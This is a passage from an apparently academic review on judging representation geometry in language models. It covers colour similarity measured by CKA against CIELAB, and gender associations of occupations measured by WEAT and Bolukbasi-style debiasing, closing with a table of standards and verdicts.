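The same study compared languages within each model. The CKA between the arrangements that two languages gave the same colours averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a colour geometry that languages partly share but that has little to do with perception. The scores are weaker evidence of sharing than they appear, because the chance level of CKA depends on the number of dimensions, and CIELAB has only three. For 122 unrelated random points, ordinary linear CKA would be about 0.96 between two spaces of 3,000 dimensions and about 0.15 between one of them and a three-dimensional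 space. The gap is smaller for real activations, but the comparisons between languages and the comparisons with CIELAB still need separate baselines.

Abdou and colleagues found that training on images as well as text made no major difference in two early models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks that process images, in which CLIP seemed to come closest to human judgments of colour similarity.

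We do not yet know how language models use their colour geometry. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on tasks such as sorting colours into warm and cool, and on that task a probe at layer 6 of Mistral reached 96.7 percent accuracy. In one model, probes for this task tended to be more accurate at layers with a higher CKA (a correlation of 0.70). But this was one of 120 correlations they computed across models, tasks and scores, and only 12.5 percent of those were significant. To judge the colours by the model's own standard, someone would have to move an activation from red towards violet and measure how the output changes.

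### Occupations and the share of women

Research on occupations has mostly used word embeddings. A common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), whose formula *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) sets out. Applied to an occupation and gender, it gives

association = average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words

A positive score means that the occupation lies closer to words like "she" and "woman" than to words like "he" and "man".

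Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017), found that such associations track the share of women in each occupation. The study also reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. According to the paper, text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

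Other studies support the link with employment. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used official United Kingdom figures and found a correlation of 0.57 between an occupation's gender association in an embedding and its balance of men and women. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used American figures and found that occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had no measurable association with either gender. It also tracked embeddings of older texts over several decades, alongside changes in women's employment.

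By this standard, the geometry orders occupations fairly accurately. The correlations are weaker evidence about distances, and they depend on the choice of country, year and similarity measure. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the test. Whitening changes the cosines, so it can change an occupation's score even though the text and the employment figures stay the same.

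### How the words ought to be arranged

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, judged the same kind of geometry by a normative standard, a rule for how concepts ought to be arranged. A gender-neutral word such as "nurse" should be equally far from the two words in any gendered pair such as "he" and "she". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "queen", are exempt. The standard fixes only some of the distances. For example, it requires only that gender not contribute to the distance between "nurse" and "surgeon".

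Suppose a representation puts "he" at 0, "she" at 1 and each occupation at the fraction of its workers who are women. Its distances match the employment figures exactly, so its distortion factor is 1 when measured against those figures. An occupation in which 90 percent of workers are women is 0.9 from "he" and 0.1 from "she". The normative standard requires those two distances to be equal, so the factor is at least 9 when measured against that standard. Both standards require the same position for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, and they differ more as the numbers become more unequal.

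To measure departures from this standard in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and used principal component analysis to extract a gender direction g. For a set of neutral words w,

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the direct bias of 327 occupations was 0.08. If "he" and "she" have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and an occupation's average cosine with the two is 0.1, a component of 0.08 makes the occupation only about 4 percent further from one pronoun than from the other.

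Even a difference this small can affect search rankings. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science student that finds two web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computer science slightly closer to male names, the search engine will rank John's page higher. For such uses they suggest c = 0, which counts any gender component as a full violation.

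The other standards mostly support the original geometry. Crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "he" and "she". The positions in a second embedding, trained with a different method on web text, had a correlation of 0.81 with those in the first. If agreement between models were the standard, the stereotypes would therefore count as correct.

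Text statistics give a less clear answer, as they did for the months. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so counting only direct pairs would classify "nurse" as male. The embedding places "nurse" closer to "female" because it also uses the other words that occur near both "nurse" and "female".

To meet their standard, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from every neutral word's vector and rescaled the vector to length 1. They then moved pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word was equally far from both. After these changes, the share of the embedding's top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" that most crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19 percent to 6 percent. Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy hardly changed.

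### Objections to the normative standard

One objection is that the embedding only reflects society, so we should change society rather than the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that computer systems should at least not amplify society's biases. The reply is sound, but whether a system amplifies a bias depends on how it uses the vectors, and their example of a search engine that amplifies bias is hypothetical.

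Another objection is that the associations are useful statistics. If most programmers are men, a program that guesses the gender of an unnamed programmer will be more accurate if it uses that fact. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that such uses may exist but recommend erring on the side of neutrality. Their search example supports a narrower answer, which is that even an accurate association about a group should sometimes play no part in a decision about one of its members. Once a page states that Mary is a computer science student, the share of women in the field is irrelevant to whether her page matches the search.

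The standard also needs a list of exempt words. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" acknowledges that the choice is partly subjective and gives the example of "rabbi", because some Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. Making pairs interchangeable can also remove real differences in meaning. For example, English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. The paper offers a softer version of the correction that preserves more of the original distances, but it was less effective at removing stereotypes.

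Removing one direction may not be enough, either. In the original embedding, "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" were among the occupations most strongly associated with "softball" rather than "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and 20 percent for "bookkeeper". After the correction, "receptionist" dropped out of the top five but "bookkeeper" remained. The rest of the similarity between "bookkeeper" and "softball" may be unrelated to gender, or gender may also affect directions that the method didn't remove.

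Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, objected to sanitising the vectors at all. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, he proposed treating biases as part of language and deciding explicitly which ones a system may act on. On this view, the normative standard applies to what a system does, not to the distances between its word vectors. This would preserve the embedding as a historical record, but every system built on it would need its own safeguard.

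### What each verdict would justify

The entries marked "untested" are comparisons that none of these studies made.

| Concept | Standard | What is compared | Verdict | What the verdict would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | World | Distances between wavelengths | Untested in models; factor of 4.8 for five ideal hues | If models form a similar circle, not using it to estimate wavelengths |
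| Colours | Training text | Co-occurrence of colour words | Untested | If the distances match, changing the text to change the geometry |
| Colours | Human judgments | CIELAB, the hue circle and similarity judgments | Partial match that weakens in later layers | Testing early layers before using vectors to find similar shades |
| Colours | Another model | Distances in a second model | Untested for current models | If they differ, checking both against people before choosing one |
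| Colours | Consensus of models | Distances that most models share | Untested | If one model departs from the consensus, looking for the reason |
| Colours | Model's own use | Changes in output when activations move | Untested | If they don't match, not steering by distance |
| Colours | Normative | An arrangement chosen for a purpose | Untested | If it fails, retraining for that purpose, such as describing colours to blind users |
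| Occupations | World | Share of women in each occupation | Order matches fairly well | Studying past employment, but not judging individuals |
| Occupations | Training text | Co-occurrence with gendered words | Direct pairs can conflict with the geometry; full set of distances untested | If the full set matches, changing the text or correcting the vectors |
| Occupations | Human judgments | Ratings of stereotypes | Moderate match | Using embeddings to study stereotypes |
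| Occupations | Another model | Positions between "he" and "she" in a second embedding | Close match | Not blaming one training method |
| Occupations | Consensus of models | Distances that most models share | Untested | If the models agree, looking for a common source in their texts |
| Occupations | Model's own use | Changes in output when activations move | Untested | If gender changes the output, correcting the model where it does so |
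| Occupations | Normative | Equal distance from "he" and "she" | Fails | Correcting the vectors, or keeping them out of decisions about people |
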